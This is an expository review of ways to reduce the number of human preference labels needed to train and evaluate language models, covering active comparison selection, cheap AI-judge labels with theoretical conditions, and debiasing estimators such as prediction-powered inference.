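Choosing which comparisons to ask for works well when the same items come up repeatedly. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared eight schemes in a simulation with 100 items, where a formula rather than people generated the answers, including ties between items of similar value. The best scheme, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss tournament used in chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. In each round, it pairs items whose predicted chance of beating each other is closest to 50%.

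With about 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain's estimates correlated more closely with the true values than those of any other scheme tested, including two that compared all 4,950 pairs. In a second simulation, random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than Swiss InfoGain did with just under 2,500. Swiss InfoGain therefore used 86% fewer comparisons, although the two simulations gave different figures for how many it needs. The result applies more to ranking chatbots than to training reward models, where a response usually appears in only one comparison.

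The saving also depends on what the learner has to estimate. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) tested a selection rule on votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, which was fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates between chatbots to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 without it, a saving of 35%. Estimating the chatbots' overall scores took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 without it, a saving of 5%.

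### Training language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found a tenfold reduction in the number of comparisons needed, using a simulated labeller. The labeller was a large reward model fitted to real human comparisons, and it predicted unseen human choices on helpfulness with 75.5% accuracy. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule chose two of them to compare. At test time, a separate reward model, trained on the labeller's choices, picked the best of 100 new responses.

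The most successful rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one head of the reward model at random and takes the response that this head scores highest, then repeats the draw until it has a second, different response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. This rule needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Picking the pair with the highest variance worked very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses whether or not comparing them would help to find the best one.

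The highest-variance rule did better in the follow-up by Asghari and colleagues, perhaps because the policy kept improving and produced fewer poor responses to ask about. A simulated labeller again made the choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched standard training on 200,000. But standard training compared only responses from the starting model, while their method updated the policy after every 64 choices. A version with the same frequent updates but random pairs also did much better than standard training, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction. Their projected thousandfold reduction at a million choices comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

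In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which two responses to compare from those written by 30 language models. An AI judge labelled the pairs. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in average benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1.

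| Selection rule | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Same two models every time | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs a response that could be the best with one that could be the worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules produced a better DPO model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

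These rules favour pairs in which one response is clearly better, so labelling them reveals little about the reward. They probably help DPO because it trains by making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a good response paired with a bad one is a useful training example even when the winner is obvious. The result in the last row of the table supports this explanation. That method always pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model and assumes that the large model wins. It used no labels and gave the best DPO result, so much of the apparent saving in labels comes from choosing better training examples.

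### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from selecting which pairs to label when training four language models of up to seven billion parameters. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 labelled the pairs, and the policy being trained wrote all the responses. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. In all six comparisons with GPT-5 models as judges, random selection had a higher average win rate than the rule. With the full GPT-5 as judge, random selection averaged 54.7% and the rule 49.0%. The rule also made each round take 20 times as long.

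Choosing comparisons deliberately rather than at random prevented some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data with a safety reward model as the judge, some runs using random selection collapsed, which lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 10 points. Deliberate selection avoided this, but it produced a similar drop for another model on general instructions, so it isn't a reliable safeguard.

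The selection rules are the more likely cause of the different results. Oh and colleagues argue that pretraining already gives models most of what they need, and that the models' own responses are informative enough without selection. Asghari and colleagues also started from a pretrained model and compared its own responses, so this can't be the whole explanation. They measured uncertainty with 100 heads on a separate reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities. Melikidze and colleagues also favoured large gaps, but their responses came from 30 models of very different quality, so there was more variety to select from.

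Choosing questions carefully also helps little when the budget is very small. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), random, diverse and uncertainty-based questions performed about equally well. The simulated interviews had at most five turns, too few to reveal much about which questions were still open.

### Answers from real people

Tests on stored human labels are more realistic than simulations, although the learner can only choose among pairs that people have already compared. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons and modelled reward as a linear function of fixed features. Over 50 runs, rewards learned from the pairs their rule selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those learned using random selection or four other rules. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie gave poor results early on but nearly matched their rule later.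 A standard design that ignored the answers did well early and then levelled off.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reports a much larger difference between selection and random sampling when learning which chatbot to use for each prompt. On MT-Bench, which has labels from people and GPT-4, selection reached almost 80% accuracy, while random sampling did barely better than guessing. Selection also did substantially better on about 33,000 crowdsourced comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Random sampling did so poorly on MT-Bench that the gap there probably overstates how much selection would improve a well-tuned learner.

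Choosing comparisons while people vote is practical. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day vote, held at a conference and online, that began with random pairs and later favoured pairs of models with close ratings. Of the 1,291 valid votes, 288 were ties or "both are bad". The vote wasn't tested against random selection, so it doesn't show how many labels the change saved.

Close pairs may also take more labour per answer, because people take longer to decide between similar options. If so, halving the number of questions would save less than half the labour. Experiments with simulated labellers leave out this extra time.

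### Combining selection with cheap labels

Cheap labels and selection can both reduce the number of human labels needed. Cheap labels can give the learner a rough reward to start from, and selection can then reserve human answers for the pairs that would correct that reward most.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tests a combination of human labels, 17 AI judges and a rule for selecting comparisons, using stored Chatbot Arena data. The main measure is an estimate of how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. This shortfall was 18.25 with human labels only and 4.88 with judges and random selection. The proposed selection rule reduced it by a further 59%, to about 2, so the judges contributed most of the improvement in this test. Accuracy in predicting human choices improved much less, from 56.8% with human labels only to 58.2% with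 judges and random selection. The method also used 8,575 earlier comparisons between human and judge labels to learn its features, which reduces any saving in human labels.

Selecting which items to label helps more when the items differ more in difficulty. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) combines cheap and costly labels to estimate how often one chatbot beats another. Choosing which items got the costly label helped far more when the data contained distinct groups of easy and hard items. Both kinds of label in this test came from AI models.

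### When chosen pairs are unrepresentative

Actively chosen pairs are a biased sample of the pairs the reward model will later judge. Suppose 90% of all pairs are easy, and a reward model gets 95% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones right. Its true accuracy is 90.5%. If the chosen pairs are half easy and half hard, its measured accuracy is 72.5%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection corrects the estimate, but only if those chances are known and none is zero. A rule that always picks the top-scoring pair gives the other pairs no chance of selection, so the developer needs a separate random sample for testing.

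The bias can also affect the reward itself when people's choices violate the Bradley-Terry model. If most of the comparisons are of close pairs, the learned reward will then fit those pairs best, and it may be less accurate on the pairs users see most often.

Choosing which pairs to label can also leave some features largely unexplored. Zhao and Jun simulated 60 easy pairs that varied in many features and 40 hard pairs that mostly varied along a single direction. The rule that picks the pairs closest to a tie mostly picked the hard pairs, and its labels gave little information about the other features. Even after 20,000 labels, it had reliably ordered far fewer pairs than the other methods.

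Standard confidence bounds also assume that earlier answers did not influence which pairs the learner asked about. To make the bounds valid again, Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm asks again at the end about every pair it chose. This roughly doubles the number of labels in the main phase, which cancels part of the saving.

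## Proofs that a cheap source with shared structure saves human labels

In active learning, the learner chooses which questions people answer, but it still learns their preferences only from those answers. A cheap source can supply part of that knowledge if its preferences share enough structure with theirs. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues prove that a cheap source can save human labels when it sorts prompts into the same groups as an expert, even if it then responds to them wrongly. Other proofs assume that the cheap and human preferences differ in only a few features, or cover methods that use the cheap source only to decide which responses people compare.

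### The limit of cheap labels alone

Suppose a student doctor and an expert each compare painkillers with a blood test for a patient who has morning headaches. The student prefers painkillers 73% of the time, and the expert prefers them 27% of the time. Unlimited labels from the student determine the student's preference exactly. If β = 1 and the starting policy picks each option half the time, training on these labels gives a policy that prescribes painkillers in 73% of cases, while the expert's ideal policy prescribes them in 27%.

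A better algorithm can't close this gap. The student's labels depend only on the prompts, the starting policy and the student's own reward, so the learner gets the same data whether or not the expert agrees with the student. It would learn the same policy in both cases and be wrong in at least one. Zhu and colleagues note that even recovering the student's own policy requires data that cover every prompt and response.

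Naively pooling the labels barely helps when the student's labels far outnumber the expert's. With 10,000 labels from the student and 100 from the expert, painkillers win 72.6% of the pooled comparisons. The learner needs some expert labels and a justified assumption that the student's labels contain information about the expert.

### The student doctor and the expert

Zhu and colleagues describe three patients, each assessed by a student doctor and an expert. The first two, a 25-year-old doctoral student and a 23-year-old master's student, have morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert orders a blood test because a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour. The third, a 40-year-old teacher, has fever, nausea and back pain. The student doctor recommends rest, a healthy diet and exercise, while the expert orders an ECG to check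 the heart.

The student is wrong about all three patients, but both doctors group the first two together and the third separately. The proof relies on this shared grouping. It represents each doctor by the ideal policy for that doctor's preferences, π̃ for the student and π† for the expert. For each prompt x, a policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and these probabilities make up its response distribution, π(·|x).

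### Three conditions

The grouping condition requires that the expert treats two prompts alike whenever the student does. In symbols, there is a fixed number L such that, for any two prompts x₁ and x₂,

d(π†(·|x₁), π†(·|x₂)) ≤ L × d(π̃(·|x₁), π̃(·|x₂)).

The distance d between two distributions is β times the largest difference in the log-probability they give to any response. If the student's two distributions are identical, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert's must be identical too. Otherwise, the expert's can be at most L times as far apart as the student's. Suppose the student refers one patient to a specialist with probability 49% and another with probability 51%, while the expert refers them with probabilities 5% and 95%. Then L must be at least 74.

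The 2024 preprint splits this into two conditions, for a total of four. One of the two requires both doctors to group prompts in exactly the same way, and the other requires a smooth relation between their distributions. In the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues replace both with the single inequality. It is weaker because it lets the student distinguish between patients whom the expert treats alike, and ruling that out was unnecessary for the preprint's proof.

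The inclusion condition requires that every response distribution the expert uses also appears somewhere among the student's:

π†(X) ⊆ π̃(X),

where X is the set of all prompts. The student may use a distribution for the wrong patients, but must use it for someone. A student who never orders an ECG fails this condition, because the expert orders one for the teacher. So does a hesitant student who never gives any treatment a probability above 70%, if the expert sometimes gives one 95%.

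The encoding condition requires that a small number of values, D, be enough to describe any of these distributions. Formally, a one-to-one function φ, the decoder, maps points in a region V of D-dimensional space to response distributions, and its outputs include all of the student's distributions. V is a line segment if D = 1, a triangle if D = 2, and in general a shape with D + 1 corners. Nearby points must give similar distributions, and similar distributions must come from nearby points. Without this condition, describing a distribution over 100-token responses could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ numbers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows that many responses, each with its own probability. Only a tiny fraction of those responses are sensible medical advice.

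All three conditions can hold even when the two doctors rarely agree. Suppose the student prescribes painkillers for headaches and a blood test for dizziness, each with 95% probability, and the expert does the reverse. The conditions hold, and swapping the two treatments corrects the student completely. An AI judge that agreed with people 80% of the time could still fail the grouping condition if it ignored a distinction that matters to them.

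Zhu and colleagues consider shared grouping plausible for a student doctor, because understanding a patient's complaint is part of basic training, but they don't expect it from crowd workers without a medical background. They suggest using the conditions to plan data collection. In this example, that would mean recruiting raters who can recognise the relevant symptoms, even if they often choose the wrong treatment.

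### An encoder, a decoder and a small adapter

Under these conditions, both policies can share most of their parts:

- student: prompt → encoder → decoder → response distribution
- expert: prompt → encoder → adapter → decoder → response distribution

The encoder τ turns a prompt into D + 1 weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. A matrix Θ uses these weights to average the corners of V, which gives a point in V, and the decoder φ turns that point into a response distribution. The expert's policy has one extra part, the adapter a, which changes the weights before the matrix uses them:

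π̃ = φ ∘ Θ ∘ τ and π† = φ ∘ Θ ∘ a ∘ τ,

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first.

The proof starts with the encoding condition, which supplies the decoder and gives every student distribution a point in V, so an encoder exists. By the inclusion condition, the expert's distributions also have points in V, from which the same decoder can produce them. By the grouping condition, two prompts with the same student point also have the same expert point, so a single function can convert student points into expert points. The inequality also limits how abruptly that function can change.

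Training has two stages:

1. The learner fits the encoder, matrix and decoder to the cheap labels, using the DPO loss.
2. It freezes those parts, inserts the adapter, and fits only the adapter to the human labels with the same loss.

The adapter works with D + 1 weights instead of whole prompts, so much less has to be learned from the human labels. Zhu and colleagues note that training on both kinds of label at once may be more efficient. They separate the stages so that they can count the human labels directly.

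### Two bounds with different exponents

Zhu and colleagues bound the number of human labels that makes the average loss on those labels close to the true average loss for every candidate policy at once. If the permitted difference is ε, and leaving out logarithms and a general constant, the bounds are

- with the cheap source: (D / ε²) × (K√D / ε)^D
- without it: (D′ / ε²) × (K′√D′ / ε)^D′

D′ is the number of dimensions in the prompt representation the learner would use on its own. Zhu and colleagues assume it is much larger than D. K and K′ depend on how quickly the response distributions can change.

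The exponents come from counting how many functions we need the labels to distinguish. To describe a smooth function on a line at a resolution of 0.1, we can cut the line into 10 pieces and record one value for each. For a function of five variables, the same resolution requires 10⁵, or 100,000, pieces. The function can have a different value on each piece, so the number of labels grows with the number of pieces.

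For the conference, Zhu and colleagues add a toy example with D = 1 and D′ = 5. Each prompt consists of five numbers drawn from bell curves, and there are three possible responses. The expert's policy depends on the prompt only through one number. The student's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by 5, so the student's preferences are much less decisive. If we keep only the powers of 1/ε, a target of ε = 0.1 takes 1,000 labels with the cheap source and 10 million without it. Halving ε multiplies these numbers by 8 and 128, respectively.

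For example, suppose the expert chooses among the three responses with probabilities proportional to e^t, 1 and e^−t, where t is a weighted sum of the five prompt numbers. The student's probabilities are then proportional to e^(t/5), 1 and e^(−t/5). When t = 5, the student gives the responses probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, while the expert gives almost all the probability to the first. The expert has the student's 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% when t = 1. The encoder has already learned how to calculate t from training on the student's labels, so the adapter only has to multiply the student's value, t/5, by 5.

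### How large the saving is

The gap between the bounds exaggerates the saving. If we use the proof's constants and set all the smoothness terms to 1 and ε to 0.1, the bound is about 660,000 human labels with the cheap source and 5 × 10¹⁸ without it. Even the smaller bound is far too high, because learning that a number should be multiplied by 5 takes far fewer than 660,000 labels.

Both formulas are upper bounds, and a learner without cheap labels may do far better than its bound. In the toy policy above, the expert's reward has only five unknown weights, one for each prompt number. By the formula for linear rewards given earlier, learning them to an error of 0.1 takes about 2,500 comparisons if the better response wins 73% of the time. With the cheap source, the learner needs only one multiplier, which takes about 500 comparisons. This saves 80% of the human labels, much less than the two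 exponents suggest. The larger saving appears only if the learner without cheap labels has to consider every smooth function of the prompt.

A pretrained model's features can also lower D′ without any cheap labels, so part of the predicted saving may come from pretraining. To show that the cheap labels account for the rest, an experiment has to give the same pretrained model to the baseline that uses only human labels.

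The bound with the cheap source also assumes that the first stage finds a perfect encoder, matrix and decoder. If the first stage leaves errors in the encoder, human labels can't remove them while it is frozen. Zhu and colleagues consider the assumption a reasonable approximation when cheap labels greatly outnumber human ones. But the first stage has to learn a policy from the full prompts without help, so the bound with exponent D′ applies to its cheap labels. In the simplified count, the first stage needs 10 million cheap labels and the second needs 1,000 human ones. The two stages cost the same if a cheap label costs a ten-thousandth as much as a human one. If it costs a tenth as much, the first stage costs 1,000 times as much as the second.

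The toy example shows how such errors might arise. Suppose t varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Prompts near t = 1 are then common, but the student gives the expert's t = 1 distribution only at t = 5, and fewer than one prompt in three million has a t that high. The decoder therefore has to extrapolate to distributions that hardly ever appear in the cheap labels. A decoder with exactly the right formula can do this, but a neural network may not.

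Strictly speaking, a student like this can't meet both the inclusion and the encoding conditions. If the expert's confidence has an upper limit, the student's limit is a fifth of that in log-odds, so the student never produces the expert's most confident distributions. If the expert's confidence has no limit, the distributions spread out indefinitely, and no smooth decoder can produce them all from the preprint's bounded region V. Dividing by 5 does satisfy the grouping inequality, with L at most 10.

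### Why the conditions are hard to check

A comparison shows which of two responses a person preferred, but the conditions concern probabilities over all responses. To test the grouping condition, we would need prompts that the student treats almost identically and enough expert labels on each to see whether the expert does too. Running this test would therefore use some of the expert labels that the method is supposed to save.

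The inequality is also hard to disprove, because on a finite list of prompts some L is always large enough unless the student treats two prompts exactly alike and the expert doesn't. A large L weakens the guarantee, since it allows a steeper adapter and the bound raises that steepness to the power D. In the referral example, where L is at least 74, the number of labels could rise by a factor of 74 if D = 1 and about 400,000 if D = 3.

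Zhu and colleagues prove only that the conditions are sufficient, so a cheap source that fails them may still save human labels. The preprint contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real sources come close to meeting the conditions.

### When the student merges two groups

The method can do worse than using no cheap labels if the student ignores a distinction that matters to the expert. Suppose half the patients have morning headaches and half have evening headaches, and the student treats the two exactly alike. The expert prefers a blood test to painkillers in 90% of comparisons for morning headaches and in 10% for evening headaches.

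The encoder learns only from the student's labels, and a perfect fit to them gives both kinds of patient the same weights. The adapter receives only these weights, so it must treat both kinds of patient the same way. Its best fit to the expert's labels is a 50% preference for the blood test, which is no better than chance for any patient. More expert labels only make the estimate of that 50% more precise.

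A learner with no cheap labels could count the expert's choices separately for each kind of headache. After 20 comparisons of each kind, the majority choice for either one is wrong with probability at most 0.2%. So 40 expert labels alone work better than unlimited labels from both doctors used in two stages.

Unfreezing the encoder would let the expert's labels separate the two groups, but the low bound would no longer apply. A pretrained model might also keep the distinction even if training on the student's labels doesn't encourage it. One check is to hold back some expert labels and plot accuracy on them as the training set grows. If the two-stage learner levels off while the labelled-only baseline keeps improving, the frozen parts have probably lost information needed to predict the expert's labels.

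### A difference in a few features

Models of plentiful and scarce data may also have similar weights for most features and different weights for a few. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) studies hotel bookings, for which clicks are plentiful and purchases are rare. In data from Expedia, an online travel agency, a high price discouraged purchases much more than clicks, since people will look at hotels they can't afford. Nearly all the other features had similar weights for predicting clicks and purchases.

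Bastani assumes that each outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise, and that

purchase weights = click weights + δ,

where only s of the d entries in δ are not zero. The method first fits the click weights by ordinary least squares. It then fits the purchase weights to the purchases, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute differences from the click weights. This kind of penalty, known as the LASSO, pushes small differences towards zero, so the purchases mainly have to identify and measure a few large ones.

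With plenty of clicks, the number of purchases needed to reach a given error, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in all the weights, grows roughly as s² log d. Ordinary least squares on purchases alone needs a number proportional to d². Bastani warns that without some structure, estimating the difference between the sources can be harder than learning from the purchases directly.

This comparison is stronger than one between two upper bounds, because Bastani proves a lower bound on the error of least squares. When the features are uncorrelated, clicks are unlimited and the sources differ in 5 features (s = 5), the bounds at 95% confidence do not guarantee any saving with 1,000 features. With 4,096 features, they guarantee that the two-step method needs about one-thirteenth as many purchases as least squares. They no longer guarantee a saving if the sources differ in 50 of the 4,096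 features.

Bastani also proves limits for two common ways of combining the data: averaging two separately fitted models, and fitting one model to both datasets with extra weight on purchases. Even with the best possible weights, each can improve on the better of the two separate models by no more than a constant factor. The limits still allow an error one-sixth that of least squares on purchases. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, least squares would need 36 times as many purchases to match that. These methods therefore can't match the two-step method as the number of features grows, but a constant-factor improvement could still be useful on a particular dataset.

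A sparse difference can help where Zhu and colleagues' grouping condition fails. Suppose clicks didn't depend on price. Two hotels that differed only in price would get the same clicks but different numbers of bookings, and an encoder trained on clicks could discard the price. Bastani's method keeps every feature when it fits the bookings, so it can restore the weight on price.

Whether a difference is sparse depends on how the features describe the options. If an AI judge differs from people only in how much weight it gives to length, and length is one of the features, s = 1. If the features are 4,096 outputs of a language model, many of them may reflect length a little, and the same bias becomes a small change in many weights. Bastani's theorem is for numerical outcomes. For choices between pairs, the second step would have to use the reward-model loss instead of squared error, and the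 constants would change.

### Imperfect rewards as guides

A cheap source can also save human labels when it is used to choose which responses people compare. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use imperfect reward models this way in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* The models can be reward models for other languages, AI judges, or formulas that compare a summary with an expert's. People make every comparison, so a cheap model's bias never enters the labels.

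Good guidance means producing the responses that the best policy would produce. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, which is the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over responses drawn from the best policy π*, where π is the policy that generates the data. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are the same and rises as π gives less probability to responses that are likely under π*. Suppose the best policy gives response A 90% of the time and B 10%. A policy that gives each half the time has a coefficient of 1.64. One that gives A only 1% of the time has a coefficient of about 81, and its data would rarely include A, the better response.

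Huang and colleagues prove that a policy with a high value also has good coverage. The value here is the average reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the bound is

coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + κ × (shortfall in value) / β.

The penalty is essential. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and response B has 0.99. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives B earns only 0.01 less than the best policy, but it never produces A. With the penalty, every policy worth considering gives some probability to each response the starting policy might produce.

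The guarantee is meaningful only when the penalty β is large compared with the range of rewards, because κ grows roughly as e^(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. If R = 1 and β = 1, κ is 9.3, and a policy that falls short by 0.1 has a coefficient of at most 1.93. If β is 0.1 instead, κ is about 490 million, and the bound is useless for the same shortfall.

Their algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization, collects human labels as follows:

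1. In a fixed share of rounds, a standard online method chooses the policy that generates a response.
2. In the other rounds, the algorithm estimates the value of the best policy for each cheap reward model, and of a policy fitted to all the human labels so far. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate.
3. The chosen policy writes one response and the starting policy writes another, and a person compares them.
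4. After the last round, the algorithm fits a final policy to all the comparisons.

The algorithm uses optimistic value estimates for the cheap models, so that it tries models it has little data on. It uses a pessimistic estimate for the policy fitted to human labels, so it chooses that policy only when there is good evidence for it.

The cheap models help most at the start. Suppose there are W of them and the best one leads to a policy that falls short by Δ. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the range of rewards, the total shortfall over T comparisons is at most about W√T until T reaches about W²/Δ². A standard bound without cheap models is √(CT), where C measures the complexity of the set of candidate policies. With W = 4, Δ = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the upper bound on the average shortfall falls to 0.1 after 1,600 comparisons with the cheap models and after a million without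 them.

The best of the four cheap models would give an average shortfall of 0.1 on its own. Anyone who knew which model was best could use it immediately, with no human labels, so the 1,600 comparisons are needed only because this isn't known in advance. Reducing the average shortfall below 0.1 depends on human labels. After enough comparisons, the policy fitted to those labels replaces the cheap models as the guide, and the total shortfall grows as √T, whatever the quality of the cheap models.

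Huang and colleagues prove that the same long-run rate holds without any cheap models. A good cheap model can make that rate apply sooner but doesn't improve it. For large language models, they use a simpler rule that replaces estimated values with win rates. The rule favours the cheap source whose responses most often beat those of the current policy, and returns to the policy's own responses once no source can beat them.

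Coverage can also improve quickly without a cheap guide. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO when the current policy generates the responses for each new batch of comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple class of policies, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of batches if each batch exceeds a threshold size that depends on coverage. A learner that sees only responses from the starting policy improves more slowly. Measuring how many labels a cheap guide saves therefore requires a labelled-only baseline that also collects comparisons of fresh responses as its policy improves.

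## Methods that correct biased cheap labels with a few human ones

The savings proved so far depend on a match between the cheap source and people, such as shared grouping or a sparse difference, which is hard to check. Debiasing does not require this match. People label a small random sample of items that the cheap source has also labelled, and the learner uses the differences between the two sets of labels to estimate the cheap source's bias. It then subtracts this estimate from a much larger set of cheap labels. The result is right on average however bad the cheap source is, but a bad source saves few or no human labels.

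### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer chatbot A's answers to chatbot B's. People compare 100 randomly chosen pairs of answers. An AI judge compares the same 100 pairs and 10,000 others. On the 100 shared pairs, the labels are:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 56 | 4 |
| People pick B | 16 | 24 |

People pick A in 60 of 100 pairs and the judge picks it in 72, so the judge overstates A's win rate by 12 percentage points. On the 10,000 other pairs, the judge picks A 70% of the time. Subtracting 12 points gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

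The human labels alone give 60%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge picks A more often in the 100 shared pairs than in the others, which suggests that those 100 pairs happened to favour A slightly.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this method its name and extend it to many other quantities. With n shared items, N other items, and labels coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimate is

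(average cheap label on the N items) + (average of human label minus cheap label on the n items).

The judge's average is the same on both sets apart from chance, so the two averages cancel and leave the human average. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(human − cheap)/n + Var(cheap)/N,

while the variance of the human average alone is Var(human)/n. In the example, these are 0.00188 and 0.0024, which correspond to standard errors of 4.3 and 4.9 percentage points. The 100 human labels are therefore as precise as 128 would be without the judge. Adding more cheap labels would hardly help, because the second term is already only about 1% of the variance.

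### The tuned weight

A poor judge can make this estimate worse than the human average. If the judge tossed a coin for each pair, Var(human − cheap) would be 0.49, about double the variance of the human labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the cheap labels a weight λ:

(average human label) + λ × (average cheap label on the N items − average cheap label on the n items).

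With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the original one. Its variance is

Var(human)/n + λ² × Var(cheap) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(human, cheap)/n,

and the weight that makes this smallest is

λ* = Cov(human, cheap) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(cheap)).

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the covariance as the share of pairs in which people pick A, times the difference between how often the judge picks A in those pairs and how often it picks A overall. With the values in the table, this is 0.60 × (0.933 − 0.72) = 0.128. The best weight is then 0.63, the estimate is 58.7%, and the standard error falls to 4.0 points. With the judge's labels, 100 human labels now give as precise an estimate as 150 would alone, a reduction of one third.

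At the best weight, the variance is

(Var(human)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between human and cheap labels. Correlation can be very different for two judges with the same rate of agreement. Take the two judges introduced at the start, which both agree with people 80% of the time. If the aim is to estimate how often people prefer the longer answer, which is again 80%, the judge that always picks it gives the same label every time, so its labels have no correlation with people's and save nothing. The erratic judge's labels have a correlation of 0.51 and save about 26% of the human labels. A judge that always picked the opposite of what people pick would be perfectly informative, with a weight of about −1.

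The developer has to estimate λ from the same few human labels, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that when both kinds of label follow bell curves, the tuned estimate beats the human average only if the absolute correlation between the two kinds exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.10 with 100 human labels and 0.35 with 10. If the judge is useless, tuning increases the expected squared error by 1% with 100 labels and by 11% with 10. Mani, Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern for yes-or-no labels.

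Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to choose the weight using half the labels, calculate the estimate using the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. With 100 labels, splitting them this way raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.14.

### From averages to a training loss

Training a reward model or a policy means minimising an average loss, and the same correction works on losses. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos and colleagues minimise

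(loss on human labels, n items) + λ × (loss on cheap labels, N items − loss on cheap labels, n items).

This covers logistic regression, and therefore a linear reward fitted to comparisons. The variance formula has the same form as before, but with gradients in place of labels. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights alters the loss on an example fastest. The saving in human labels now depends on how strongly the gradients from cheap labels correlate with those from human labels.

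Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to DPO. If ℓ(pair, label) is the usual DPO loss on one comparison, their debiased loss is

(average of ℓ(pair, AI label) over the N AI-labelled pairs) − (estimated bias),

where the estimated bias is

average of w × [ℓ(pair, AI label) − ℓ(pair, human label)] over the n human-labelled pairs.

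The AI judge also has to label those n pairs. The weight w is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets.

When the judge and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the correction. Let m be the reward gap that the policy implies in favour of the judge's choice. When the two disagree, the bracket is −log σ(m) + log σ(−m), which equals −m. Subtracting it adds m to the loss, so training shifts reward towards the person's choice.

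The student doctor in the earlier example prefers painkillers to a blood test 73% of the time, while the expert prefers them 27% of the time. Training on unlimited labels from the student gives a reward gap of 1 in favour of painkillers. With enough expert labels, the corrected loss has its minimum at a gap of 1 in favour of the blood test. The method also works when the student treats morning and evening headaches alike, a case in which the frozen encoder of the two-stage method fails, because the corrected loss is right on average for every policy, including those that treat the two kinds of headache differently.

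In practice, the straight-line term m could let a flexible network lower its loss without limit. The ordinary DPO loss flattens out once the policy clearly favours the preferred response, but m keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. The network could memorise the few pairs on which the judge and people disagree, then keep widening the gaps on those pairs. Xia and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that all candidate rewards are bounded.

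*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* describes a similar loss for image generators, and Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, show that it is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. Pairs without a human label keep the cheap label. For the others, the training label is

cheap label + (total pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − cheap label).

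If people label a quarter of the pairs, the method multiplies the difference between the human and cheap labels by 4 and adds the result to the cheap label. A pair with a cheap label of 0 and a human label of 1 then gets a training label of 4, and a pair with the reverse labels gets −3. If people labeled only 1% of the pairs, the factor would be 100, so a few disagreements would dominate the training.

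Pham and colleagues also prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1 over the total number of pairs, even if the cheap labels stay biased. But the proof requires the factor above to stay bounded, so the number of human labels has to grow in proportion to the total. An error proportional to 1 over the number of human labels would then shrink at the same rate, so the result does not show that cheap labels reduce the number of human labels needed.

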